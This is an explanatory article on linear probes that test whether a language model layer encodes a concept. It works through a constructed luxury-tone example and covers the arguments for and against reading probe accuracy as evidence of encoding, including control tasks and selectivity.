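# Linear concept probes: testing whether a layer of a neural network encodes a concept such as luxury tone

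## What a linear probe measures, with luxury tone as the example

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal numbers to test whether they separate inputs that have some property from inputs that lack it. The network does not change while the probe learns. The property, or concept, can be anything that people can label in examples. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained probes for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy.

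Suppose a company fine-tunes a language model by training it further on the company's own luxury advertising copy. Someone on the team then asks whether layer 20 encodes luxury tone, and whether it did before the fine-tuning. A probe measures only how accurately one classifier labels one set of passages, and researchers disagree about how much can be concluded from that accuracy.

### Layers and activations

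A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. The embeddings then pass through a stack of processing blocks called layers. Some models have 30 layers or fewer and others 80 or more (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026, *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*). Each layer produces one vector per token, called an activation, which typically holds several thousand numbers. Llama-3-8B, one of the models that Abdelwahab and colleagues probed, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. A passage of 30 tokens therefore produces 960 activations, and a probe of "layer 20" can use only the 30 from that layer.

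Each block computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector. At any depth, the vector therefore equals the original embedding plus everything the blocks so far have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Information from block 5 stays in the sum unless a later block removes it. So a probe may find luxury tone at layer 20 even if earlier blocks added all of that information and block 20 added none.

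Elhage and colleagues also point out that the residual stream has no privileged axes. If you rotate the whole space and rotate the weights to match, the model behaves the same. There is therefore no particular reason to expect a single coordinate to encode luxury tone, so a probe is trained to find a direction, which is a weighted combination of all the coordinates. The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that such directions exist for many human concepts. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) explains that, under this hypothesis, an activation's position along a concept's direction measures approximately how much of the concept is present.

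The remaining choice is which token's activation to use. In models of this kind, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole passage. The luxury example below uses the last token. Averaging over all tokens is a common alternative, and neither method is always better. Abdelwahab and colleagues got higher accuracy with averages in most layers, while Hazenoot and colleagues found that the best method depended on the concept.

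If every passage ends in a full stop, the last token's embedding is the same for all of them, so a probe on that embedding can do no better than chance. Anything a probe picks up from the last token at layer 20 must have come from the earlier words through the model's computation. The ambition probes of Abdelwahab and colleagues follow this pattern in Llama-3-8B. They scored close to 50% on the last token before the first block, 81% after block 1 and 91% after block 15.

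### Fine-tuning and LoRA

A model's weights are the numbers that determine what each block computes. Full fine-tuning starts from the weights of the base model and updates all of them, which for GPT-3 means a new set of 175 billion numbers for every task. To avoid this, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze the original weights and trained a small addition to them. LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation. Where the base model multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W₀, the adapted model computes

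h = W₀x + BAx

and training changes only B and A. These two matrices are long and thin. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers; with a rank of 8, B and A together contain 65,536, or 256 times fewer. Across the whole of GPT-3 the method can cut the number of trained parameters by a factor of 10,000, Hu and colleagues report. B starts at zero, so at the first step of training the adapted model is exactly the base model. The method remains a standard starting point, and *BaLoRA* (2026) builds a Bayesian version of it.

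"Small" here refers to the number of trained parameters, and the effect on activations could still be large. An update to block 3 changes what that block adds to the residual stream, and therefore the input to every later block, so the activations at layer 20 can shift even if the weights of block 20 are unchanged. The activation vectors keep the same number of dimensions, so one can run the same passages through the base model and the fine-tuned model and compare the vectors at the same layer and token.

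### The probe and its two scores

Let x be an activation. The probe has one weight for each number in x, collected in a vector w, and one further number b. It computes

score = w·x + b

where w·x means: multiply each number in x by its weight and add up the products. A standard function then turns the score into a probability that the passage has the concept:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A score of 0 gives p = 0.5, a score of 2 gives 0.88, and a score of −2 gives 0.12. For a toy activation of two numbers, x = (3, 1), with weights w = (0.8, −0.6) and b = −1, the score is 2.4 − 0.6 − 1 = 0.8 and the probability is 0.69, so the probe labels the passage as luxury. Activations with a score of 0 form a flat boundary, and w is perpendicular to it, pointing towards the luxury side. Training sets w and b so that labelled passages fall on the correct sides.

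The measure that counts is held-out accuracy, the share of passages not used in training that the probe labels correctly. Accuracy on the training passages means almost nothing. For Llama-3-8B, the probe has 4,097 adjustable numbers, while the luxury example has only 360 training passages. In a space with that many dimensions, some flat boundary will nearly always separate 360 points perfectly, even if their labels are random.

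Unlike accuracy, the AUC (area under the curve) doesn't depend on where the probe's boundary sits. It is the probability that the probe gives a random luxury passage a higher score than a random plain one, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect ranking. The two measures can differ considerably. Hazenoot and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B a yes-or-no question about whether sentences from company reports and news articles concerned the environment. Its answers were right for 86.4% of the sentences, but the AUC of its yes-probabilities was 0.969, so it ranked the sentences almost perfectly but put the boundary between yes and no in the wrong place. Similarly, if fine-tuning shifts all the activations slightly in one direction, a probe's accuracy can fall while its AUC stays the same.

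### A constructed data set for luxury tone

No published study appears to have probed for luxury tone, so the data in this example are invented. They cover 240 products, 20 in each of 12 categories such as watches, sofas and luggage. A copywriter describes each product twice, once in luxury tone and once plainly, with the same facts and at a similar length. A plain description might read: "The watch has a 40 mm steel case and an automatic movement. It comes with a leather strap and is water-resistant to 50 metres." The luxury version might read: "Forty millimetres of steel house a self-winding movement. The leather strap settles to the wrist, and fifty metres of water trouble it not at all."

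This gives 480 passages. Nine categories, or 360 passages, train the probe. The other three, 120 passages, test it.

The pairing removes the easiest shortcut, which is to identify the product instead of the tone. If the luxury passages described watches and the plain ones described buckets, a probe could score 100% by telling watches from buckets. Splitting by category also makes the test harder, because learning that "timepiece" goes with luxury doesn't help a probe classify passages about sofas. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) took a similar precaution with German texts by humans and by AI. It grouped each human original with all the AI texts derived from it, and never divided a group during cross-validation (repeated splitting into training and test sets).

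A probe that guesses gets 50% on this set. One that labels 108 of the 120 test passages correctly has a held-out accuracy of 90%. The margin of error is roughly five points either way if the passages are treated as independent, but it is somewhat larger in practice because they come in pairs and from only three categories. Computing the AUC means comparing each of the 60 luxury passages with each of the 60 plain ones, which gives 3,600 pairs.

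The labels need a definition, and published definitions exist for related concepts. The instructions for classifying captions in *Social Media Ready Caption Generation for Brands* (2024) describe a "sophistication" personality as upper-class, glamorous, good-looking, charming, feminine and smooth. A probe trained on such labels would learn to detect some femininity as well as luxury.

The nearest real counterpart to a luxury-tone probe is probably the work of Hazenoot and colleagues, who probed for environmental, social and governance content with 2,000 human-labelled sentences for each. Their best probes reached held-out accuracies of 95.1%, 92.2% and 86.4%. Those figures combine the scores of nearly all layers, so they describe the layers together rather than a single layer such as layer 20. A classifier that used only counts of words and word pairs reached 85.6% on governance, which makes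 the probe's 86.4% look less impressive.

### Four questions about layer 20

When people ask whether a layer "encodes" luxury tone, they may have any of four things in mind.

Held-out accuracy directly measures only how well a linear probe can read the tone from the layer. The result applies to these passages and to the contrast between luxury and plain tone. It may not carry over to the contrast between luxury and legal or comic writing.

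*Is the tone a main direction of the layer?* Activations vary between passages for many reasons, such as the product being described. A main direction accounts for a large share of this variation, but a probe can succeed on a direction that accounts for very little. *Representation biases* (2025) describes a network in which two features played the same role in the output, yet one explained over 50% of the variance in the layer before the output and the other only around 5%. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that the direction for whether a statement is true accounted for between 0.5% and 17% of the variance at layer 25 across five tasks. Even 0.5% is well above the 0.02% that each dimension would have if the variance were split evenly over 4,096 dimensions, but a search for the largest differences between activations would still miss such a direction.

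To test whether the output depends on the tone, one has to specify the output, such as the next sentence of copy or the answer to "Is this luxury copy?" A layer can carry information that the model doesn't use in its answer, or even uses in the wrong direction. In Laubrock's experiments, probes separated human from AI texts well, but the models' own answers did not and often ranked the texts in the wrong order.

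*Did fine-tuning change the layer?* Answering this requires training one probe on the base model and another on the fine-tuned model. Suppose the first labels 109 of the 120 test passages correctly and the second 112 (constructed numbers again). The tone was then already readable before the company trained on any luxury copy. The difference of three passages is not evidence that fine-tuning made the tone more readable, or that the layer stayed the same. The two groups of activations may have moved further apart, or the direction between them may have turned, with little effect on accuracies already this close to the maximum. Behaviour can also change without much change in readability. When Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled authorship judgments to a model's fine-tuning data, the model's answers shifted considerably, but the probes on the text itself changed little.

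*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV, or Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, which has two parts. The first trains a linear classifier on activations, for example to tell striped images from random ones, and keeps the direction perpendicular to the boundary. This direction is the vector w from above, and the paper calls it a concept activation vector (CAV). The second part tests whether a small step along that direction would raise the network's output for "zebra". People who ask for a "TCAV-style probe" often want only the classifier, which can show that a concept is readable from the activations but not that the output depends on it. The luxury set also differs from the standard recipe in using plain descriptions rather than random text as negative examples. Kim and colleagues call the result of such a contrast between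 two chosen sets a relative CAV.

Researchers disagree about what a successful probe shows. One view, which *Concept activation vectors* (2025) gives as a possible reading, is that high accuracy means the network has encoded the concept. Sceptics hold that accuracy reveals little about the model, because the probe itself may be responsible for it. For example, *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that a probe may memorise the identities of words. A third view is that we need to see the output respond to the concept before concluding that the model uses it. Bau Lab's *Tutorial*, a set of course notes on interpretability, therefore assigns ordinary probes to testing whether a concept is encoded and TCAV to testing whether the model uses it.

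## The case that linear separation shows a layer encodes the concept

On the most optimistic view of probes, layer 20 encodes luxury tone if a linear classifier can use that layer's activations to distinguish luxury passages from plain ones outside its training set. This view depends partly on what "encode" should mean and partly on how later layers process the activations they receive.

### Probes at every layer

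Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced linear probes as a general tool for studying neural networks. They trained a separate linear classifier on each layer of an image classifier to predict the same classes as the network itself. They compared these probes to thermometers that take the temperature at many places at once, because no training signal passed from the probes back into the network.

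One of their networks was ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. A probe on the raw pixels misclassified 99% of the validation images. The error was 94% after the first of the network's 16 main blocks, fell at almost every later block, and reached 31% after the last.

Deeper layers put information about a photograph's class into a more usable form, but they can't add to it. Each layer is computed from the one before, and the data processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, implies that such a chain can only keep or lose information about its input. The pixels therefore contain at least as much information about the class as the last layer does. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference in form with a picture of a lion, shown once as an image and once as a printout of the file's bytes. The printout contains more information, but only the image would let a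 person recognize the lion quickly enough to escape.

The best argument for this view is probably that a useful definition of "encodes" must account for how easily the information can be read. If the word meant only "contains information about", the question would be trivial, because the text itself contains all the information about whether its tone is luxurious, and so does the full list of token embeddings. "A linear classifier can read it" is the simplest definition that accounts for ease of reading.

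ResNet-50 differs from the luxury example, though, because the last step of an image classifier is itself a linear classifier. Training therefore pushes the final layer to separate exactly those 1,000 classes, and separation in earlier layers is a by-product. Alain and Bengio note that one can also train probes on other labels, but language models aren't directly trained to separate luxury copy from plain copy linearly, so there needs to be another reason to expect that they do.

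### Why the classifier is linear

The main reason to say that a layer encodes a linearly separable concept is that the next block could use the concept directly. Each neuron in block 21 starts by computing a weighted sum of its inputs, which is the same operation as the probe's w·x. The block normalises its input first, which complicates the comparison slightly. If a probe with weights w separates luxury from plain passages at layer 20, a neuron in block 21 could have much the same weights and respond to luxury tone in a single step. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument for features in general. If a passage were instead luxurious whenever exactly one of two coordinates was high, no weighted sum could detect that, and the model would have to do more computation before a neuron could respond to the tone.

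The second reason is that a linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the layer's activations, so any more complicated processing must already have happened inside the language model. A large neural network trained on layer 1 could learn to recognise luxury tone by itself if it had enough labelled passages, so we would learn little about layer 1 from its success.

Linear probes are also easy to train reliably. The training problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Alain and Bengio were reluctant to add more layers to their probes partly because the problem would no longer be convex.

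None of this guarantees that a linear split exists. The linear representation hypothesis supplies the expectation that it does. In the version that Elhage, Hume and colleagues give, a network represents each feature as a direction, and an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by its strength:

x = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

For a passage about a luxury watch, d₁ might be the luxury direction, d₂ the watch direction and so on. If all the directions had length 1 and were perpendicular, the dot product of x with d₁ would be exactly a₁, the strength of the luxury tone, whatever the product. In practice the directions probably overlap a little. Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks can store more features than they have dimensions, which they call superposition. In one example, five features share two dimensions by pointing to the corners of a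 pentagon. Neighbouring directions then have a cosine of 0.31, so a feature of strength 1 adds 0.31 to each neighbour's score. Overlaps can be much smaller in a space of 4,096 dimensions, but a luxury score may still contain small contributions from other features.

In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) give a possible reason why language models represent concepts linearly. They studied a simplified mathematical model of next-token prediction in which hidden concepts shape the text. They showed that the training objective and the bias of gradient descent (the standard training algorithm) together favour linear representations, and they confirmed some of the theory's predictions in LLaMA-2.

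This is weaker support for a linear split at layer 20 than it may appear. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) points out that the theory covers only the final layer, just before the model computes its output. Experiments tend to find the clearest linear separation in the middle layers, and nobody has explained why. The survey also counts 447 papers from 2025 that use the phrase "linear representation hypothesis", and finds that a substantial fraction of the literature assumes the hypothesis to justify linear methods.

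The hypothesis also has a strong version, that all features are directions, and a weak one, that some are. The strong version is false, because some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, for example. But a luxury probe needs only one feature to be a direction, and Lee and colleagues propose a definition that can be tested for one feature at a time. For a given model, layer, feature, population of inputs and tolerance ε, the layer linearly represents the feature if there are weights W and b for which the average error of Wx + b over those inputs is at most ε.

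If an error means a wrong label, the average error is 1 minus the accuracy. A good probe then directly establishes encoding, because the definition requires that such a probe exist. The only remaining uncertainty is statistical. Suppose, as before, that the base model's probe labels 109 of the 120 constructed test passages correctly, or 91%, with a margin of about five points. That would be good evidence that the layer meets a 20% error tolerance, but it wouldn't settle whether the layer meets a 10% tolerance.

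### How to train the probe

For the constructed luxury data and a model with 32 layers, the procedure has seven steps.

1. **Label the examples.** Here the copywriter's 480 passages already have labels.
2. **Run the frozen model once on each passage and save the activations.** With one token per passage, this gives 480 × 32 = 15,360 vectors. Saving them makes it cheap to fit many probes. Alain and Bengio could process about 100 images per second by running ResNet-50, and 6,000 per second by reading saved activations from disk.
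3. **Choose a token, or average over all of them.** The luxury example uses the last token, as does *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) for probes that separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences.
4. **Standardise each coordinate.** Subtract its mean and divide by its standard deviation, using only the training passages to compute both. Otherwise, coordinates with large values would have an advantage in the next step.
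5. **Fit a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights.** This is the classifier from the previous section, with one extra term in its training objective.
6. **Test it on the three unseen product categories.** The 120 test passages play no part in any earlier choice.
7. **Repeat steps 4 to 6 for every layer and plot accuracy by depth.**

In step 5, the weights w and the number b minimise

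−(1/N) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ) + α‖w‖²

where p(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the probe assigns to the correct label of passage i. A correct label with probability 0.88 adds about 0.13 to the sum, and one with probability 0.12 adds about 2.1, so confident mistakes are expensive. The second term is the squared length of w, multiplied by a constant α. The penalty matters because many boundaries separate the 360 training passages perfectly, and α‖w‖² favours those with small weights. One can choose α by leaving out each of the nine training categories in turn. Many researchers simply keep a standard setting, C = 1.0, where C is large when the penalty is weak. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) uses that setting in a design with a demanding version of step 6. Its probes learn to recognise correct medical answers from questions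 in textbook style only, and the test covers new facts in other styles too.

*It's How You Ask* (2026) applied the usual method, a standardised logistic probe, to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with 2,068 samples. The probe identified with 98.8% accuracy which of two dialects a prompt used, while a probe for the gender of the name at the end of the prompt reached 71.7%. Both were most accurate at layer 5 of 28. So the method doesn't give high accuracy for every label, even with the same model and the same kind of text.

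### The concept activation vector and the difference of means

For a logistic probe, the concept activation vector (CAV) is the weight vector w. If step 4 standardised the activations, dividing each weight by that coordinate's standard deviation gives the direction in the model's original coordinates.

There is also a simpler direction that needs no training. The difference of means is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it:

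v = μ₊ − μ₋

*Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) compares this direction with two trained probes, a logistic regression and a linear support vector machine. The support vector machine looks for the boundary with the widest gap between the two groups.

In a constructed example with two numbers per activation, two luxury passages have activations (2, 1) and (3, 2), and two plain ones have (0, 1) and (1, 0). The luxury mean is (2.5, 1.5) and the plain mean is (0.5, 0.5), so the difference-of-means direction is (2, 1). The midpoint between the means is (1.5, 1).

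A passage's score is twice its first number plus its second. The midpoint scores 2 × 1.5 + 1 = 4, so the boundary is 4. The luxury passages score 5 and 8 and the plain ones score 1 and 2, so the direction separates the luxury passages from the plain ones.

A support vector machine instead gives the direction (1, 1). The closest luxury and plain points are (2, 1) and (1, 0), and the widest gap between the two groups lies along the line joining them.

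| Passage | Activation | Score along (2, 1) | Score along (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luxury A | (2, 1) | 5 | 3 |
| Luxury B | (3, 2) | 8 | 5 |
| Plain A | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Plain B | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| Boundary | | 4 | 2 |

Both directions classify these passages perfectly, but they are 18 degrees apart and can disagree about new passages. For example, an activation of (3, −1.5) scores 4.5 on the first and 1.5 on the second, so the first probe labels it luxury and the second plain. Logistic regression can end up near either direction. With equal numbers of luxury and plain passages, a very strong penalty moves it towards the difference of means, and a very weak one moves it towards the direction with the widest gap.

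So "the luxury direction" partly reflects the choice of classifier. This matters to anyone who wants to use the direction itself, but it matters less for the claim that the layer encodes the tone, which requires only that some direction separates the passages.

### Accuracy by depth

When Kim and colleagues introduced TCAV, they plotted the held-out accuracy of their concept classifiers at each layer of an image network. Colours were easy to separate at every layer. More abstract concepts, such as objects, became easier to separate in the higher layers. This agreed with earlier findings that low layers detect simple features such as edges and higher layers combine them.

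Kim and colleagues described these accuracies as a "lower-bound" approximation of where the network learns each concept. The caution makes sense because a layer may encode a concept in a form that no linear boundary can capture, and a linear probe's accuracy would then understate how well the layer encodes it.

They also looked for signs that a CAV captures more than its training pictures. They trained one for "CEO" and used it to sort photographs of stripes. The three highest-ranked pictures all showed pinstripes like those on business suits. The test was small and informal, but its result is hard to explain if the classifier had only memorised its examples.

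Language models produce similar profiles. *Steering Without Breaking* reports results from sentiment probes on four diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in several rounds rather than writing it word by word.

The largest model in *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) is LLaDA, which has 32 layers numbered from 0. Its probe accuracy rose from 86.4% at layer 0 to 95.5% at layer 14 and 98.1% at layer 23, then stayed almost level. In SEDD, a much smaller model, probe accuracy fell from 81.5% to 77.8% over the first few layers, then recovered to 83.2%.

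The layer where a concept is most readable depends on the concept. According to *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), toxicity and sentiment became most readable in the later layers of Gemma-2-2B, and truthfulness around the middle. Scores for reasoning fell between layers 6 and 14 and recovered at layer 15.

A constructed profile for luxury tone in the base model might look like this:

| Layer | Test passages labelled correctly (of 120) |
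|---|---|
| Embedding | 60 |
| 4 | 92 |
| 12 | 107 |
| 20 | 109 |
| 28 | 108 |
| 32 | 105 |

The embedding score is exactly chance because every passage ends in the same full stop. On the encoding view, roughly the first 12 blocks make the tone linearly readable at the last token, and it remains readable in later layers. Layer 20 beats layer 12 by only two passages, which is too small a lead to show that layer 20 is special. Picking the best of 32 layers by test score and then reporting that score usually overstates the layer's accuracy slightly, because the top score is partly luck. It is safer to choose the layer using the nine training categories.

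### Abstract concepts, company reports and voices

Luxury tone is more abstract than colour and perhaps vaguer than sentiment, so the most relevant evidence comes from probes for similarly loose concepts.

Abdelwahab and colleagues tried to keep easy clues out of their data on ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. They took sentences from old books and had a language model write two passages with the structure of each, one with the concept and one without. One ambition pair contrasts "I aim to reach a million followers this year" with "I need the followers to see this". They also removed passages that named the concept outright, with words such as "ambitious" or "aspire". This left between 8,296 and 15,350 examples per concept, of which a fifth were used for testing.

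They then trained probes on every layer of seven models from three families. The 91% for ambition in the middle of Llama-3-8B was typical. At layer 15, Gemma-2-2B also reached 91%, and Qwen2.5-0.5B, with only half a billion parameters, reached 89%.

Two further results support the encoding view. When Abdelwahab and colleagues compressed Llama's activations from 4,096 numbers to 80, the ambition probe still scored 80% at layer 15 and 88% at layer 32, so most of its success didn't depend on having thousands of adjustable weights. Probes trained on random labels, a control discussed in the next section, fell to about 50%. The researchers also applied the probes, which had been trained on short passages, to 50 new stories per concept, each 32 sentences long, with the concept in only two sentences. On average, the ambition probe's output rose above 0.5 in those two sentences and fell below it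 again afterwards.

The main weakness is that the same language model wrote the training and test passages. As Abdelwahab and colleagues acknowledge, test accuracy may not show how well the probes would do on truly different text.

The study by Hazenoot and colleagues doesn't have this problem, because its sentences came from real documents and three experts labelled them. The probes worked on four frozen models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. Their best accuracies were only 0.6, 1.2 and 3.3 percentage points below those of classifiers that other researchers had fine-tuned for environmental, social and governance content.

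With 1,000 training sentences and 500 test sentences, the probes also scored higher than the models' own yes-or-no answers in all 12 combinations of model and topic, by 6.1 points on average. As in Laubrock's experiments, the activations contained a distinction that the answers only partly reflected.

Hazenoot and colleagues also tested whether the score measures how much of a concept is present. They varied how many sentences in a ten-sentence paragraph concerned the topic. For probes on averaged activations, the rank correlation between the score and that number was between 0.82 and 0.93, where 1 means that both put the paragraphs in the same order. This would be expected if position along a direction reflects the amount of a concept, although adding governance sentences to a paragraph isn't quite the same as making a single sentence more about governance.

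Hazenoot and colleagues placed each sentence inside a prompt meant to direct the model towards the topic. On governance, the choice among seven prompts changed the accuracy of last-token probes by 3 to 5 points, so the activations partly reflect the prompt. A team that wants to know what layer 20 encodes when the model processes only a product description would need to leave such a prompt out.

*As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) contains the closest published counterpart to a tone probe. It studies two voices in which chatbots talk about themselves. In the "disclaimer" voice, a model denies or limits its inner life ("I'm just a language model"), and in the "experiential" voice, it claims one ("I feel"). Maczan collected 9,600 responses from eight pairs of base and instruction-trained models with up to 9 billion parameters. Another language model labelled the voices, and its disclaimer labels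 matched a human's on all of a sample of 87.

Logistic probes on middle-layer activations then predicted, for each voice, whether a token belonged to a passage in that voice. Averaged over the eight models, the AUC was 0.82 for the disclaimer voice and 0.81 for the experiential one. Both are clearly above chance but well below the 0.91 to 0.98 that Hazenoot and colleagues report for their probes. The tasks differ a lot, since Maczan's probes classified single tokens and disclaimers were rare. Maczan's probes also used activations from text the model was generating, whereas the luxury probe uses activations from finished copy.

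Maczan also computed a difference-of-means direction for each voice in three models. If the voices were opposite ends of one scale, the two directions would have a cosine near −1. The cosines were between 0.17 and 0.44 (angles of roughly 64 to 80 degrees), so the voices look like two separate features.

This warning applies to the luxury example. Luxury minus plain gives a single direction by construction, so a high score on it could mean more luxury or less plainness. To tell these apart, the team could add a third set of ordinary product descriptions, compute luxury minus ordinary and plain minus ordinary, and check whether the two directions are opposite.

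### What the view claims

Abdelwahab and colleagues write that reasonable accuracy "suggests that the property is encoded" in the model. For layer 20, the claim is that, on passages like those in the test, the model's computation up to that point has put luxury tone into a form that a single linear step can extract.

Lee and colleagues call this a claim about the formation of a representation, as distinct from its use. Careful advocates of probing accept the distinction. Maczan describes the probe results as correlational and bases the causal claims on separate experiments that changed the activations. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026), which probes for features of style such as sentence length and hedging, likewise treats linear separability as insufficient to show that a model uses a feature.

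On this view, a failed probe also doesn't prove that the concept is absent, because the researcher may have chosen the wrong labels. Lee and colleagues describe a model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62% to 75% accuracy. When researchers relabelled the same pieces as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99%. If a luxury probe did badly, the team might similarly find that the model separates formal from casual copy, or expensive products from cheap ones, much better than the copywriter's two categories.

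## The case that probe accuracy says little about the model

Sceptics accept that linear classifiers often separate activations well, but argue that this can happen for reasons that have little to do with what the model has learned. High-dimensional spaces make separation easy, a flexible probe can learn the task on its own, and a linear probe can recover a surprising amount of information even from a network with random weights.

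### Why any labelling of 360 passages is separable

Suppose we place N points in d dimensions and give each of them one of two labels. There are 2^N ways to do this. A theorem usually credited to Thomas Cover counts how many of them a flat boundary through the origin can separate:

C(N, d) = 2 · Σ (N−1 choose i), summed over i from 0 to d − 1

The points must be in general position, which means that any d or fewer of them are linearly independent. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the formula by adding one point at a time. Take a labelling of the old points that some boundary separates. If one of the separating boundaries passes through the new point, we can nudge it to either side, so both labels for the new point work. Otherwise only one label works. Forcing a boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so the first case covers C(N, d−1) labellings,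 and therefore

C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1)

When N is at most d, the sum in the formula includes every nonzero binomial coefficient. These add up to 2^(N−1), so C(N, d) = 2^N and every labelling is separable. The probe also has the offset b, so its boundary doesn't have to pass through the origin. The offset acts as one extra dimension, and the condition becomes N ≤ d + 1. In a plane, for example, a line can separate three points under all 8 labellings, unless the points lie on one line. For the corners of a square, a line can separate 14 of the 16 labellings. The two exceptions give each pair of opposite corners its own label.

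The luxury example has 360 training passages in 4,096 dimensions. This is far below the limit of 4,097 passages, so a probe can score 100% on the training passages whatever their labels, and training accuracy is uninformative. Collecting somewhat more data wouldn't change this. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, showed that a linear classifier can still separate a random labelling half the time with two points per adjustable weight, or 8,194 passages here.

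The embedding layer is an exception, because its identical last-token vectors are not in general position.

Cover also asked whether perfectly separating a training set determines how a new point should be classified. With 360 passages in 4,096 dimensions, it doesn't, because every labelling of 361 points is separable too. One perfect boundary puts the 361st passage on the luxury side, and another puts it on the plain side. The training method determines which boundary the probe uses, and that boundary is useful only if luxury passages resemble each other in a way that carries over to new passages. Cover's calculation doesn't account for such resemblance.

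This is why held-out accuracy is informative when training accuracy isn't. If the labels were random, the probe would classify about 60 of the 120 test passages correctly. The constructed result of 109 is nearly nine standard deviations above that, assuming the passages are independent.

### Control tasks and selectivity

We still can't tell from a good held-out score how much of it comes from the layer and how much from the probe. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to find out. They studied ELMo, an early language model with two layers above its word embeddings, and trained probes to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech.

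A control task, used for comparison, gives every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and keeps that label wherever the word appears. If "dog" is assigned "adverb", it is labelled an adverb in every sentence. The labels follow no linguistic pattern, so a probe can succeed only by identifying each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

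| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |

The linear probe and the small neural network are similarly accurate on real labels, but the neural network is nearly as accurate on nonsense labels. Its high accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes. The extra flexibility also seems to have caused some mistakes. The neural network often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, and Hewitt and Liang suspect this is because it combined two clues, the final "s" and the fact that the word is part of a name. The linear probe made this mistake much less often.

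These results support the usual preference for linear probes, but the linear probe still got 71.2% of the random labels right. Hewitt and Liang suggest thinking of probes as craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. This directly challenges Alain and Bengio's comparison of probes to thermometers.

Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear part-of-speech probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Word identities are probably easier to recover from the first layer, and a probe can use them as a shortcut to the part of speech.

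### A control task for luxury tone

Shuffling the labels of the 480 passages and training the probe again is the obvious control for luxury tone, but it doesn't measure how much the probe can memorise. If each passage gets its own random label, nothing learned from the training passages helps with the test passages, so even a probe with unlimited capacity scores about 50% on them. Shuffling is still a good check for mistakes such as the same passage appearing in both sets. Abdelwahab and colleagues' random-label probes fell to about 50%, which probably tells us little about how much those probes could memorise.

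Hewitt and Liang's control works because words recur, so a probe that memorises a word's label in training can reuse it when the same word appears in the test sentences. For product descriptions, the recurring unit could be the product or the brand. Suppose the 240 products belong to 30 brands with eight products each (constructed, like all the luxury data). The team labels 15 brands "luxury" and 15 "plain" at random, and every passage gets its brand's label, whatever its actual tone. Six products from each brand go into training and two into the test, which again gives 360 training passages and 120 test passages.

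The original split by product category may not work for this control, because the probe can learn a test brand's random label only if that brand also appears in the training set. Assigning random labels by product instead would require several descriptions of each product, some in the training set and some in the test set.

Suppose the probe gets 70% on the random brand labels and 91% on the real tone labels with the same split, so its selectivity is 21 points. The 70% would mean that the activations reveal the brand fairly often and that the probe can learn an arbitrary label for each brand. This ability doesn't help with the real task in the paired data, because every brand has equal numbers of luxury and plain passages. In ordinary company copy, where some brands are nearly always described in luxury tone, it could account for much of a probe's accuracy.

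The second of two controls in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) would suit such unpaired copy. The paper's probes predict whether transplanting an activation from a language model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. The first control gives all activations at a position the same random label. The second shuffles the real labels among the activations at each position, which preserves only each position's success rate. The real probes beat this second control in all 50 cases, by an average AUC margin of about 0.28 on the Llama model and 0.26 on the Qwen model. The team could similarly shuffle tone labels within each brand. A brand with 90% luxury copy would keep that proportion, so the gap between the real and shuffled scores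 would show how much the probe detects about tone beyond what the brand alone predicts.

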